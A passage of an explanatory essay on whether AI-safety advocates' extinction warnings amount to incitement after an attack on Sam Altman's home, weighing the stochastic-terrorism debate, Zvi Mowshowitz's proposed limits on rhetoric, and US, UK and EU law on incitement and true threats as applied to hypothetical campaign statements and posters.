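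Tenobrus adds that Democrats used the term when Republicans criticised the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and Republicans used it when the left protested against immigration enforcement. City Journal's *The Stochastic Terror Lie* makes the same complaint from the right. A critic linked its writer's appearance on Tucker Carlson's television show to the attack on Paul Pelosi, the husband of the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi.

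The objection works well against claims about a single attack, including most claims about the attack on Altman. It works less well against the general claim, which researchers could test by comparing rates of violence where people hear more or less of the speech in question. Similarly, nobody can prove that smoking caused one particular man's cancer, but the claim that smoking causes cancer is easy to test. *Stochastic Terrorism and Incitement to Violence*, an article in the journal Perspectives on Terrorism, notes that the term has had little scholarly attention, which may partly explain why it remains so easy to misuse.

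Tenobrus' objection also does not apply to veiled instructions. When another poster brought up Henry II's supposed question about who would rid him of a troublesome priest, Tenobrus answered that this was plain incitement and a different matter.

Even if the concept is sound, it fits some warnings much better than others. Angove's description requires a speaker who demonises someone, and he thinks writers on the subject pay too little attention to the role of lies. A researcher who sincerely estimates the chance of extinction and names nobody hardly fits that description. Kirchner came closer when he said, as Techdirt reported, that letting OpenAI develop superintelligence was "equivalent to allowing the murder" of everyone on earth, although he apparently believed it.

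### The words that Mowshowitz would give up

Mowshowitz's rule for his own side, to stop assigning blame but keep describing the danger, covers several kinds of statement:

| What an advocate might say | Mowshowitz's advice |
|---|---|
| That people at AI companies are "murderers", "mass murderers", "child murderers" or "evil" | Stop |
| After an attack: "what did you expect", or that the companies "brought this on themselves" | Stop |
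| That violence is the "inevitable result" of failing to stop the companies | Stop |
| That an opponent is lying about what he believes | Only with very strong evidence |
| "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" | Keep, if the speaker believes it |
| A probability of extinction, often called p(doom) | Keep |
| That Claude Mythos is a "weapon of mass destruction" | Keep, if the speaker believes it |

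Mowshowitz objects to the first group of phrases because he thinks they bring "far more heat than light" and more risk than benefit. He accepts an unqualified "if X, then Y" from speakers who think Y very likely, perhaps above 90 per cent, and wants less confident speakers to estimate the probability. He also admits that he might be wrong about particular phrases.

He applies the rule to his allies. He criticises PauseAI for writing after the attack that it "is that peaceful path", which he thinks could inflame the situation for little gain, and he calls a statement by Stop AI's co-founder Guido Reichstadter "quite bad". But he has no objection to the rhetoric of a PauseAI document about Mythos, although he disagrees with much of its content. He also notes that politicians in both parties regularly break the same rules on subjects unrelated to AI.

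By drawing up the list, Mowshowitz concedes that rhetoric matters, and he says that advocates who hear violent people repeating their words should take a hard look at their messaging. A critic could then ask why he stops at insults, since a 90 per cent chance of extinction is surely more frightening than the word "evil". The best answer is that a probability helps people decide what to do about AI, and nobody can debate the danger without some such claim, whereas calling an executive evil adds almost nothing to that debate. A doctor who delivers a fatal diagnosis gently accepts that her words affect the patient, but that is no reason for her to hide the diagnosis.

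One reader raised the harder objection that Mowshowitz cannot separate cause from blame. Drunk drivers go to prison for deaths they never intended, because the deaths were foreseeable. If building superintelligence would foreseeably kill everyone, listeners can work out that the builders are culpable. The rule might therefore calm angry listeners less than Mowshowitz hopes. It could still help, since listeners would have to reach the accusation alone, without a movement repeating it to them. An executive who sincerely thinks that his company makes the world safer is also not a murderer in the ordinary sense, even if he is disastrously wrong.

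The rule can also have a chilling effect, which Mowshowitz discusses only briefly. Some advocates believe that AI executives are behaving wickedly, and it is usually lawful to say so. The effect occurs when an advocate stops saying so only because she fears being accused of incitement.

Critics also differ in how much they ask advocates to give up. Mowshowitz rejects outright the view that nobody may say AI could kill everyone, but he is sometimes willing to negotiate with critics who say only that speakers have a moral duty to put it less plainly. In *Dismantling "Stochastic Terrorism"*, elevin11 draws a similar line for political speech in general. He argues that the state should not punish speech on vague accusations of incitement, but that civil society should reject hateful speech.

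### Whether condemning violence is enough

Safety groups condemned the attack quickly. The president of the Future of Life Institute called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" the same day in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). Critics were often unmoved. In *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, the technology investor Garry Tan called Moreno-Gama a PauseAI member and his attack the "predictable endpoint of an ideology backed by billions". Dossier considered the most important question to be what kind of ideas had convinced someone that throwing the bottle was reasonable.

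PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) disputes that he was an activist. He joined its public Discord chat server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators thought one was ambiguous and warned him. He attended no events and had no role in the group. After the attack, PauseAI banned him. A moderator began deleting his messages, as is usual after a ban, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them. This record counts against Tan's description and shows that the group enforced its rules before it had any reason to worry about its reputation.

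Some critics think the ideas themselves make violence seem reasonable, and advocates have given two reasons why believers should still reject it. Yudkowsky mostly argues that violence would fail, because he wants to convince even readers who have no moral objection to it. Critics then accuse him of implying that violence might be acceptable if it could succeed. Mowshowitz finds this unfair. He argues that people discuss whether violence works because almost everyone already agrees that it is wrong, and he says it would be immoral even if it were effective. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* also calls the attacks "morally wrong" and says the group avoids personal attacks because they are unethical, whether or not avoiding them helps its cause. The same article repeats the extinction warning, citing the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of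 a 10 to 20 per cent chance within three decades.

The moral answer reassures the public more, but it may do less to dissuade someone tempted by violence. In *Taking political violence seriously*, the LessWrong contributor complains that Mowshowitz's absolute condemnation would not move a person who thinks violence could work, and that such a person needs to hear their own reasoning taken seriously and then refuted. Yudkowsky's essay suits that reader better. A movement that wants to prevent attacks as well as avoid blame for them probably needs both answers.

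Advocates' conduct is better evidence of their intentions than their statements. In *You can't trust violence*, one advocate reports phoning AI companies' security teams in 2025 to warn them about Sam Kirchner, who had disappeared after hinting at violence against OpenAI. This is hard to reconcile with the accusation that advocates secretly hope for attacks. The same advocate's claim that concern about AI "is simply a fact, not a radical or violent ideology" is less convincing. A commenter replied that dangerous movements also think their core beliefs are facts, and that a movement shows it is safe by not being dangerous.

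PauseAI also argues that silencing groups like itself would make violence more likely, because people would remain frightened but become "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone". Moreno-Gama's case seems to weaken this argument, since he had found PauseAI's server and its peaceful campaigns and allegedly turned to violence anyway. But he never took part in those campaigns, so he may have been one of the isolated people PauseAI has in mind. Mowshowitz predicts that, over several years, most violence by people worried about AI will have nothing to do with extinction. If he is right, silencing extinction warnings would prevent little of that violence.

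## What the law counts as incitement

Sriram Krishnan wrote that safety advocates had "helped incite" the attack on Altman's home. He was free to use the word loosely, but since 1969 the US government has had to meet a demanding test before it can punish anyone for incitement. That test protects nearly all political speech, including speech that openly approves of violence.

### The Brandenburg test

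The test for incitement comes from the Supreme Court's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, invited a Cincinnati television reporter to a rally on a farm. The station's film showed 12 hooded figures, some armed, burning a large cross. Nobody else was there except the news crew. Brandenburg said at the rally that if the President, Congress and the Supreme Court went on suppressing the white race, "it's possible that there might have to be some revengeance taken".

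Ohio prosecuted Brandenburg under a 1919 law that made it a crime to advocate the "duty, necessity, or propriety" of violence as a means of political reform. The trial court fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to between one and 10 years in prison. Twenty states and two territories had adopted similar laws between 1917 and 1920, and in 1927 the Supreme Court had upheld California's, reasoning that advocating violent change was so dangerous that a state could outlaw it. In 1969 the Court overruled that decision and threw out Brandenburg's conviction. It held that a state may punish people for advocating force or lawbreaking only if the advocacy is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is also "likely to incite or produce such action".

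A prosecutor has to prove intent, imminence and likelihood. Intent means that the speaker wants her words to lead to lawbreaking or knows that they will. It isn't enough that a reasonable person would have foreseen it.

Imminence means that the lawbreaking must be about to happen. Justice Louis Brandeis explained the reason in 1927, when he wrote that if there is time to answer bad advice with argument, the remedy is more speech, not enforced silence. Likelihood depends on the audience. A man who orders three bored passers-by to burn down a courthouse may intend them to do it, but they are very unlikely to obey.

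"Lawless action" includes nonviolent offences such as trespass and blocking a doorway, so organisers of civil disobedience can come closer to incitement than people who predict human extinction.

The Court also distinguished "mere abstract teaching" that violence is morally necessary from "preparing a group for violent action and steeling it". A philosopher could lawfully publish an essay arguing that it would be right to kill the heads of AI companies, which goes far beyond an extinction warning. So even if Krishnan were correct that violence is the "logical outcome" of believing Yudkowsky and Soares, a prosecutor could not use that to prove incitement. Justice William Douglas, who agreed with the result, quoted Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who had written that "every idea is an incitement." Holmes meant that people act on any belief unless another belief outweighs it, so a rule against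 ideas that could lead to action would cover every idea.

The Court was less protective in 1951, when it upheld the convictions of Communist Party leaders by asking whether the gravity of the evil they threatened, "discounted by its improbability", justified restricting their speech. Under that test, a small chance of a terrible crime could be enough to silence someone. Dossier attributes similar reasoning to safety advocates, in which a modest probability of extinction justifies almost anything. Under Brandenburg, the violence has to be near and likely, however terrible it would be.

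The test does much less to protect people from investigation. Douglas complained that an official who may question a witness about his politics "roams at will through all of the beliefs of the witness". He wanted to put belief entirely beyond the reach of subpoenas, but he was not writing for the Court.

### What counts as imminent

In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the Supreme Court applied the test to an angry remark made in a crowd. During an antiwar demonstration at Indiana University in May 1970, 100 to 150 people blocked a street, and the sheriff and his deputies walked up it to clear them. As the sheriff passed, Gregory Hess, who was standing off the road, said loudly, "We'll take the fucking street later", or possibly "again". The sheriff arrested him for disorderly conduct. Indiana's courts upheld his conviction, finding that he meant to stir the crowd to further lawbreaking and was likely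 to succeed.

The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. It held that Hess had, at worst, advocated illegal action "at some indefinite future time", and that he had not directed his words at any particular person or group. It also held that Indiana could not punish his words on the ground that they had a "tendency to lead to violence". Weiss-Blatt and Abrams claim roughly that apocalyptic rhetoric has this tendency. They may be right about how some listeners react, but that would not be enough for a conviction.

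Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the three dissenters, thought a man who says such a thing loudly while facing a crowd could well be urging it back into the street. He also thought the majority had substituted its own reading of the facts for the trial court's. Reasonable judges can therefore disagree about a speaker facing an excited crowd. They would have less reason to disagree about a book or a podcast, whose audience is scattered and may not read or hear the words for months.

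### When listeners do turn violent

Nobody acted on Hess's words, but in the Supreme Court case *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co.* (1982), some of the speaker's supporters had committed violence.

In 1966 black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, began boycotting white merchants to demand, among other things, desegregated schools, black police officers and jobs in the shops. Charles Evers, who worked in Mississippi for the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, led the campaign. In 1969, days after a police officer shot dead a young black man, Evers told several hundred people that if any of them were caught in a "racist" store, "we're gonna break your damn neck". Supporters had already attacked some people who ignored the boycott, shooting at houses, throwing a brick through a windscreen and, according to one account, whipping an elderly bricklayer. The merchants sued, and a Mississippi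 judge held 130 defendants, including Evers and the NAACP, jointly liable for about $1.25 million.

The Supreme Court reversed the judgment. It described three ways in which a speaker could be liable for other people's violence:

- He authorised, directed or ratified the particular acts.
- His speech was likely to incite lawless action, and such action followed within a reasonable period.
- His speech helps to prove that he gave violent instructions on some other occasion.

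Evers was not liable on any of the three. With one possible exception, the attacks in 1966 came weeks or months after his speech that April, and the trial judge found no violence at all after the speeches of 1969. But the Court added that if violence had followed his strong language, there would have been "a substantial question" whether he was liable. A speaker could not rely on Claiborne if he threatened people in front of an angry crowd and his listeners attacked someone that evening. Moreno-Gama named several prominent advocates as influences in January 2026, and the firebomb came in April. Those advocates are in a much stronger position than Evers was because he, unlike them, had talked about breaking necks.

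The decision also protects groups. The Mississippi judge had held the national NAACP liable partly because it never repudiated what Evers did. The Supreme Court answered that nobody has a legal duty to repudiate acts he would not otherwise be responsible for. A member is also not liable for other members' violence unless the group had unlawful aims and he specifically intended to further them. On these principles, PauseAI had no legal duty to condemn the firebombing, though doing so was sensible, and Moreno-Gama's 34 messages on its server do not make it liable for his actions.

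*In defense of fiery words*, by the free speech group FIRE, applies the three cases to the accusations that followed the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. It argues that if heated language were incitement, Democratic states could prosecute people who call politicians "murderers" for supporting abortion rights, and Republican states could prosecute people who call President Trump a "Nazi". By the same reasoning, calling the head of an AI company a murderer is not incitement, although Mowshowitz asks his allies not to do it.

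FIRE also reported that Attorney General Pam Bondi had suggested the federal government might bring "incitement" prosecutions against people who celebrated Kirk's death. Such cases would almost certainly fail, because praising a past crime rarely urges anyone to commit another immediately. But a threat from the Attorney General can still frighten people who don't know about Brandenburg.

### Lawsuits for damages

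Safety advocates have more reason to worry about private lawsuits than about prosecution. An injured person can sue without persuading a prosecutor, and has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. Even a defendant who wins may spend years and a great deal of money on the case.

*Rice v. Paladin*, a 1997 federal appeals court decision, concerned *Hit Man*, a guide for contract killers published by Paladin Press. In 1993 James Perry, who had bought the book, followed many of its instructions when he murdered Mildred Horn, her disabled eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse at Horn's home in Maryland. Horn's former husband had hired Perry in the hope of inheriting the boy's medical settlement. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders.

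The court let the suit go ahead, holding that Brandenburg protects abstract advocacy but not detailed instructions that a publisher supplies in order to help people commit murder. The relatives did not have to show that the killing was imminent when Paladin sold the book. The case was unusual, though, because Paladin had accepted for the sake of argument that it intended to help criminals. Paladin later settled and stopped selling the book.

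An extinction warning contains no instructions, so Rice hardly affects it. Someone who published a guide to making firebombs along with the home addresses of AI executives would face much greater legal risk.

The suit against DeRay Mckesson could affect far more campaigners, because it does not depend on his having advocated violence. Mckesson, a nationally known Black Lives Matter activist, joined a protest in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, on 9 July 2016, after police there shot and killed Alton Sterling, a black man. Some people in the crowd looted a shop and threw water bottles at the police, and some walked onto a highway. Then someone threw a rock or a piece of concrete that hit an officer, John Ford, in the face. Ford lost teeth, suffered a concussion and eventually left the police. Nobody has identified the thrower.

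Ford argues that Mckesson is liable for negligence, or failing to take reasonable care, because he led the crowd onto the highway and should have foreseen a violent clash. Ford does not claim that Mckesson threw the rock or asked anyone else to.

The case has now lasted a decade. A trial judge dismissed it in 2017, and the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, revived the negligence claim in 2019. The US Supreme Court set that ruling aside in 2020 because it was unclear whether Louisiana law allowed such a claim. Louisiana's highest court then said it did, and the Fifth Circuit revived the claim again in 2023. After both sides had gathered their evidence, the trial judge ruled for Mckesson in 2024.

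On 19 March 2026 a Fifth Circuit panel overturned that ruling two to one and sent the case to a jury. Judge Edith Jones (2026), in *Ford v. McKesson*, relied on Ford's testimony that Mckesson had told protesters to go into the road and on Mckesson's own account of his part in the movement. The trial judge had thought the claim was defeated by a 2023 Supreme Court decision on true threats, which ruled out negligence as the standard for punishing a speaker. Jones replied that the decision "changes nothing about this case". In any event, she thought, a jury could find that Mckesson had intended disorder, because blocking a road is disorder.

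Judge Carolyn King dissented. She thought the evidence showed that Mckesson was a guest invited by local organisers and that he had retweeted the details of their event. Ford had conceded that the crowd was too loud for him to know what Mckesson said to it.

On 30 July, the Fifth Circuit voted ten to six against Mckesson's request for the whole court to rehear *Ford v. Mckesson* (2026). Judge Don Willett wrote for the six dissenters that an intention to obstruct traffic is not an intention to break an officer's jaw. He found it odd that, under the panel's reasoning, a speaker who openly calls for violence is protected unless the violence is intended, imminent and likely, yet someone who leads a peaceful crowd into a road may have to pay for a stranger's assault merely because it was foreseeable. Nobody knows who threw the rock, so it could have been an opponent of the protest. Willett warned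 that a provocateur could make speaking "ruinously expensive" for an organiser, which would reward the kind of provocation that worries Yudkowsky. Judge James Ho answered that the First Amendment "protects protest, not trespass", whatever the cause.

On 20 November 2026 the ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation that represents Mckesson, asked the Supreme Court to take the case. As of early December, the Court had not said whether it would, and no jury had decided whether Mckesson was liable.

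For AI campaigners, the risk depends mostly on what they organise. According to Jones, a protest leader becomes liable only by encouraging others to break the law, so a lawful demonstration of the kind PauseAI US holds is fairly safe even in the Fifth Circuit. An organiser who leads people to blockade an AI company's office is more exposed if somebody in the crowd throws a bottle. An author who writes that AI may kill everyone leads no crowd. But a volunteer in Houston may not draw these distinctions if all she has heard is that a man spent ten years in court over a rock he did not throw. Willett's prediction that people would "think twice before organizing, promoting, attending" protests is plausible, but it is a judge's forecast rather than a measurement.

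### Four statements put to the test

An AI campaigner might make any of these statements. The fourth is invented.

| Statement | Intent | Imminence | Likelihood | Incitement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" | Fails | Fails | Fails | No |
| A post saying it is "time to actually act" | Unclear | Doubtful | Fails, unless readers are ready to break the law | Almost certainly not |
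| Yudkowsky's 2023 call for states to be willing to bomb a rogue data centre | Fails | Fails | Fails | No |
| A speech telling a crowd outside an office to storm it now | Meets | Meets | Meets, if the crowd is willing and able | Yes |

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional prediction. It contains no call to action, so it isn't advocacy of lawbreaking. If a reader finished the book and attacked a laboratory the same night, a prosecutor could show that the book had influenced him. But the prosecutor would have no evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares wanted or expected the attack, since they argue for a treaty.

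The post is harder to interpret, because "act" could mean phoning a senator or throwing a firebomb. "Time to" suggests urgency, but the post states no unlawful aim, while Hess at least spoke of taking the street "later." But if someone had just proposed burning a particular building that evening, several people had offered to come, and the writer replied with those words, a jury might find that he meant them to go and that they were likely to. Online posts can meet the imminence requirement. A federal appeals court found that some posts by the animal rights campaign SHAC were incitement, partly because they gave a time for a coordinated online attack.

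Without such a context, the writer faces little risk of criminal liability. A moderator may still object, as PauseAI's did to an ambiguous message from Moreno-Gama. A private group can set a stricter standard than the Constitution allows the state to set, and it would be foolish for the group to wait until lawless action is imminent.

Yudkowsky's article, published in *Time* in March 2023, is the only one of the three real statements that openly advocates force. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a big cluster of AI chips, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and that they should run some risk of nuclear war to enforce the ban. Some readers objected that this went well beyond enforcing a treaty, since the target might never have signed one. That objection is reasonable,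 and it is far from clear that such a strike would be legal under international law.

The article meets no part of the incitement test, though. Yudkowsky was asking governments to adopt a policy, not urging readers to break the law. The strike would come only after an agreement that did not exist, and his readers could not carry it out themselves. People who think he was reckless about nuclear war have a serious argument against his policy, but that argument does not show incitement.

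For example, a speaker with a megaphone might shout to a furious crowd outside an AI company's office, "They're in there right now. The door's open. Get in and smash it up!" Some people have brought crowbars, and there is one guard. She meets the incitement test because she wants the crowd to break the law immediately and they probably will. This would be true even if she never mentioned extinction. She could also be charged if the crowd never got past the guard, because lawbreaking only has to be likely. If she had told them to come back next month, the lawbreaking would not be imminent. If she were speaking to a dozen people holding candles at a vigil, a prosecutor would struggle to prove that lawbreaking was likely.

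A statement that passes this test may still be a crime of another kind, such as a true threat.

### Britain and the European Union

Many safety advocates live in countries that give speakers less protection. In the United Kingdom, the Terrorism Act 2006 makes it an offence to publish a statement that a reasonable person would understand as encouraging members of the public, directly or indirectly, to commit terrorism. The publisher must intend this effect or be reckless about it, which means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk of causing it. Indirect encouragement includes glorifying terrorism in a way that invites people to copy it. The prosecution does not have to prove that an attack was imminent or likely, or that the statement encouraged anyone. The maximum sentence is 15 years.

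The book title would be lawful in Britain too, since it doesn't encourage anyone to commit terrorism, and Yudkowsky's article addresses governments, not members of the public. The post is riskier. It probably says too little by itself to count as encouragement, but a reasonable person who saw it under a photograph of Altman's burning gate might read it as an invitation.

Britain differs most from the United States in how it treats admiration for an attacker. Strangers cheered Moreno-Gama on social media, which is protected speech in the United States. A person in Britain who called him a hero and told others to follow his example could face prosecution if a court accepted that the firebombing was terrorism. A court could do so because the UK's broad definition of terrorism includes serious violence or damage to property meant to influence a government or intimidate a section of the public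 for an ideological cause.

The European Union's 2017 directive on combating terrorism requires the member states it binds to punish "public provocation to commit a terrorist offence". The speaker must intend to incite terrorism, and the message must create a danger that somebody will commit it. Recklessness is not enough, so the rule is narrower than Britain's. However, the danger need not be immediate, and glorifying an attack can count. The directive applies in the Netherlands, where PauseAI began. Its preamble excludes "radical, polemic or controversial views" on sensitive political questions, which include even the bleakest extinction warnings.

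## What the law counts as a true threat

A statement that is not incitement can still be a crime if it frightens the person it is about. Suppose a man writes to the head of an AI company, "I will burn your house down next spring." This is not incitement, because he has urged nobody to do anything and spring is months away. But it is a true threat, which the First Amendment does not protect.

Incitement causes harm only if it persuades listeners to act, but a threat harms its target as soon as he believes it. He may hire guards, move his family or resign, even if the speaker never intended to carry out the threat. Judge Marsha Berzon explained why this difference matters in her dissent in the Ninth Circuit's *Planned Parenthood of the Columbia/Willamette, Inc. v. American Coalition of Life Activists* (2002), a case about posters of abortion doctors. If listeners have time to think before they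 act, the violence is their own considered choice, so the law usually punishes them and not the speaker. A threat causes fear without any such choice. Berzon therefore thought a threat need not be imminent, and that a later date could make it worse because the target stays afraid for longer.

### Threats and hyperbole

In 1966 Robert Watts, an 18-year-old opposed to the Vietnam War, told a discussion group at a rally in Washington that he would refuse to be drafted. If the army ever made him carry a rifle, he said, "the first man I want to get in my sights is L.B.J.", meaning President Lyndon B. Johnson. The group laughed, but a jury convicted him of threatening the President.

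In *Watts v. United States* (1969) the Supreme Court ordered Watts's acquittal. It noted that his remark depended on something he had sworn would never happen, and that his listeners took it as a joke. It called the remark a crude way of "stating a political opposition to the President". Political hyperbole of this kind is protected, even when its literal words describe a killing.

The Court defined true threats in *Virginia v. Black* (2003), which concerned a state ban on burning crosses to intimidate people. A true threat is a statement in which the speaker means to communicate "a serious expression of an intent to commit an act of unlawful violence" against a particular person or group. The speaker need not plan to carry it out, since the law aims to protect people from the fear of violence as well as the violence itself. Virginia could therefore punish someone who burns a cross to terrify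 a family, but the justices would not let the state treat the burning alone as proof of that aim, because Klan members also burn crosses at their own rallies.

### What the speaker must realise

Neither case settled what happens when a speaker frightens someone without meaning to. The Supreme Court's *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) dealt with that question.

Between 2014 and 2016 Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a local singer, whom the Court calls C. W. They had never met and she never replied. She blocked him repeatedly, and each time he opened a new account. Some messages were banal ("Good morning sweetheart"), while others suggested that he was watching her. In one he wrote that "staying in cyber life is going to kill you". She stopped walking alone, slept badly and cancelled some performances.

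Colorado convicted Counterman of stalking and sentenced him to four and a half years. The state's courts asked only whether a reasonable person would find the messages threatening. Counterman argued that prosecutors should also have to show that he understood the messages seemed threatening.

Seven of the nine justices agreed with him and sent the case back to Colorado. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of them, held that a prosecutor must prove at least recklessness, which in a threats case means that the speaker "consciously disregarded a substantial risk" that others would take his words as threatening violence. A speaker may therefore be guilty even if he had no wish to frighten anyone, but not if he never imagined that his message could sound menacing.

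Kagan accepted that this rule would let some frightening people go free. She thought it justified because a stricter rule would deter lawful speakers who are unsure whether their words count as a threat, worry that a court will get it wrong, or fear the legal bills. The recklessness requirement gives these speakers a margin for error.

The margin protecting lawful speech is narrower for threats than for incitement, where the prosecution has to prove intent. Kagan explained that incitement is "a hair's-breadth away" from political advocacy, whereas lawful speech that resembles a threat is usually further from politics.

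In a separate opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Counterman should win but thought recklessness too low a standard for threats in general. She noted that many of the Court's threat cases had involved heated political speech. She also quoted an earlier judge's warning that people "whose ideas or views occupy the fringes of our society" have more to fear, since juries are more likely to hear their rhetoric as dangerous. Many safety advocates hold a belief that a typical juror might find bizarre, so the warning could apply to them.

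### The "wanted" posters

In 2002 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, decided a case in which a political poster became a threat because of what other people had done. The Supreme Court has never decided such a case.

In March 1993 Michael Griffin shot and killed David Gunn, a doctor, outside an abortion clinic in Pensacola, Florida. Activists had circulated "wanted" and "unwanted" posters with Gunn's name, photograph and address. That August someone shot and killed George Patterson, who ran the clinic where Gunn worked and had also appeared on a poster. In July 1994 Paul Hill murdered a third doctor, John Britton, after helping to prepare an "unwanted" poster about him.

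Many anti-abortion activists condemned the killings. Several who would not formed the American Coalition of Life Activists (ACLA). At a press conference in Washington in January 1995, the group unveiled a poster headed "GUILTY" that accused 13 doctors, whom it called "the Deadly Dozen", of crimes against humanity. It gave some of their home addresses and offered $5,000 for information leading to their arrest, conviction and loss of medical licences. The next day the FBI offered the doctors protection and advised them to wear bulletproof vests. An allied magazine, whose publisher knew about the FBI's advice, then reprinted the poster.

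In August the group released a poster about one doctor, Robert Crist, with his home and work addresses. It asked readers to write, hand out leaflets or picket his neighbourhood.

ACLA followed in 1996 with the Nuremberg Files, which it presented as dossiers for future trials of people involved in abortion. An ally put them online the next year. The site listed about 200 "abortionists" and about 200 judges, politicians and other supporters of abortion rights. A legend explained that a name in black meant a doctor still working, a name in grey meant one who had been wounded, and a line through a name meant one who had been killed. Gunn, Patterson and Britton had lines through their names.

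None of this material told anyone to hurt a doctor. But Warren Hern, who was on the Deadly Dozen poster, testified that he expected to be assassinated "as night follows day", and Crist stopped practising for a while.

Four doctors and two clinics sued under a 1994 federal law that bans using threats of force to intimidate abortion providers. In 1999 a jury awarded them about $526,000 in compensation and $108.5 million in punitive damages. The trial judge also banned the defendants from publishing the posters with intent to threaten the plaintiffs and ordered them to hand over their copies.

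Three Ninth Circuit judges threw out the verdict in 2001. They reasoned that the First Amendment protected ACLA's speech because it had at most exposed the doctors to violence by unrelated people. A larger Ninth Circuit panel then reheard the case and restored the verdict by six votes to five. Each side included judges appointed by presidents of both parties.

Judge Pamela Rymer, writing for the majority, conceded that the posters contained no threatening language but found a threat in the "poster pattern." Three times, a poster had appeared and its subject had then died. She argued that by 1995 the format itself had become a death threat, and that ACLA knew it. One of its leaders had testified that "if I was an abortionist, I would be afraid." Rymer compared the posters to the rental trucks an activist had parked at an abortion clinic after the Oklahoma City bombing, in which the bomber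 used a truck of the same make. She held that most of the Nuremberg Files was protected speech, and that only the plaintiffs' entries in the list tracking the dead and wounded amounted to a threat, when read together with the posters.

Judge Alex Kozinski, writing for all five dissenters, answered that a true threat "warns of violence or other harm that the speaker controls". The killers of Gunn and Patterson had no connection with the posters about them. Hill had helped to make Britton's poster, but he was not a defendant, and nearly everyone else who made such posters had been nonviolent. One plaintiff, Elizabeth Newhall, testified that she feared "all the John Salvis in the world". Salvi had murdered two clinic workers and had no known link to any poster. Kozinski thought Charles Evers's talk of breaking necks, which the Supreme Court had protected, was far more threatening than anything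 ACLA said.

Judge Stephen Reinhardt added that political speech in public deserves more protection than words aimed privately at one person. Berzon wanted proof that the defendants had meant the doctors to take the posters as a threat from ACLA or its agents. The jury had heard repeatedly that such intent did not matter.

Kozinski's objection is strong because the majority's own definition required the posters to express an intention to do harm, and there was little evidence that ACLA would do any. But one defendant, Michael Bray, had been to prison for conspiring to bomb ten clinics, and several others had signed a petition supporting Hill after he killed Britton. A doctor who knew this had some reason to fear the people behind the poster as well as strangers who might see it.

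The dissenters also worried about the damages. Kozinski wrote that the defendants had been "crucified financially" and that other speakers with heated opinions would learn from it. The trial judge later upheld the punitive damages in full. In the Ninth Circuit's *Planned Parenthood of the Columbia/Willamette Inc. v. American Coalition of Life Activists* (2005), three judges found the award unconstitutionally large and cut it to $4.73 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Damages Reduced in Clinic Harassment Case*, or about nine times the compensation. That was still ruinous for defendants who said they could not pay even the compensation, and it came almost ten years after the doctors had sued.

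*Counterman* partly supersedes the decision, since a jury would now have to find that the speakers realised how the doctors might read the posters. The ACLA defendants would probably still lose on that point, given what they said about the fear posters caused. But *Counterman* was about one man's own messages, so the Supreme Court did not decide whether a speaker can be liable for hinting at violence by people she does not control. The 2002 ruling remains the leading guide in federal courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

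### Three posters about AI

Suppose a campaigner puts up a poster that reads, "Superintelligent AI will probably kill everyone, including you." The poster is not a true threat, even if it terrifies people and she wants it to. All eleven judges accepted that a doctor who says "You have cancer and will die within six months" is not making a threat, and neither is a passer-by who shouts "Get out of the way of that bus." Like the doctor, the campaigner does not control the harm she describes, and she is trying to prevent it.

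The campaigner's next poster shows a photograph of a company's chief executive under the words "GUILTY: killer of everyone on Earth". She has singled out a person and accused him of something monstrous, which Mowshowitz would ask her not to do, but she has not said that anyone will hurt him. Rymer allowed that the first "wanted" poster, about Gunn, may have been "a purely political message" when it appeared. She also treated as political the claim that abortion doctors are killers who deserve to die. The campaigner's poster is therefore lawful under both Rymer's reasoning and Kozinski's.

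Then suppose someone firebombs the executive's house, and a week later the campaigner reprints the poster with the executive's home address added. The words about AI have not changed, but the executive now has good reason to wonder what the address is for. It adds nothing to the argument that AI is dangerous, and it tells an attacker where to go. It would also bring to mind the list of addresses in Moreno-Gama's document.

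Even so, a prosecutor might well lose. The doctors could point to a pattern of three posters followed by three murders, whereas no known poster preceded the single attack on Altman's home, and nobody was hurt. The prosecutor's case would be much stronger if the campaigner added a picture of the burning gate or the word "next", sent the poster to the executive's family, or had already praised the attacker. *Counterman* would then offer her little help, because it would be hard to believe that she had not noticed how threatening the poster looked.

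Advertising a peaceful vigil at the address would strengthen her legal position, but a court could find a threat anyway. ACLA's posters also called only for lawful action, and six judges still found them threatening. She could avoid the problem by giving the company's office address instead.

AI campaigners begin to face legal risk when they suggest physical harm to a particular person, and the risk rises sharply if they also say where that person lives. A prediction of extinction does not create this risk, however certain or frightening it is. Guido Reichstadter's 2024 remark about AI developers and bullets came much closer to doing so. It was probably lawful, since he named nobody and did not say that he or his friends would use violence, but a developer who read it could reasonably have been alarmed.

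The 1994 law that the doctors used does not cover AI companies, so an executive could not bring the same lawsuit. Prosecutors can use other laws, including a federal ban on sending threats across state lines and California's criminal threats law, which Moreno-Gama is charged with attempting to violate. California also makes it a crime to post someone's personal details online in order to frighten them and prompt others to harass them.

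Berzon also feared that officials who dislike a kind of speech could help make it punishable by publicly calling it threatening, because anyone who repeated it would then know how people took it. In the case before her, an FBI agent and two US marshals had told the jury that they had warned the doctors of a serious "threat". An extinction warning is not a threat, so a White House adviser's statements could not make it punishable in this way, but official statements could have that effect on a borderline poster. A campaigner who had read officials' statements linking such posters to the firebombing would find it harder to persuade a jury that she had never thought of the risk.

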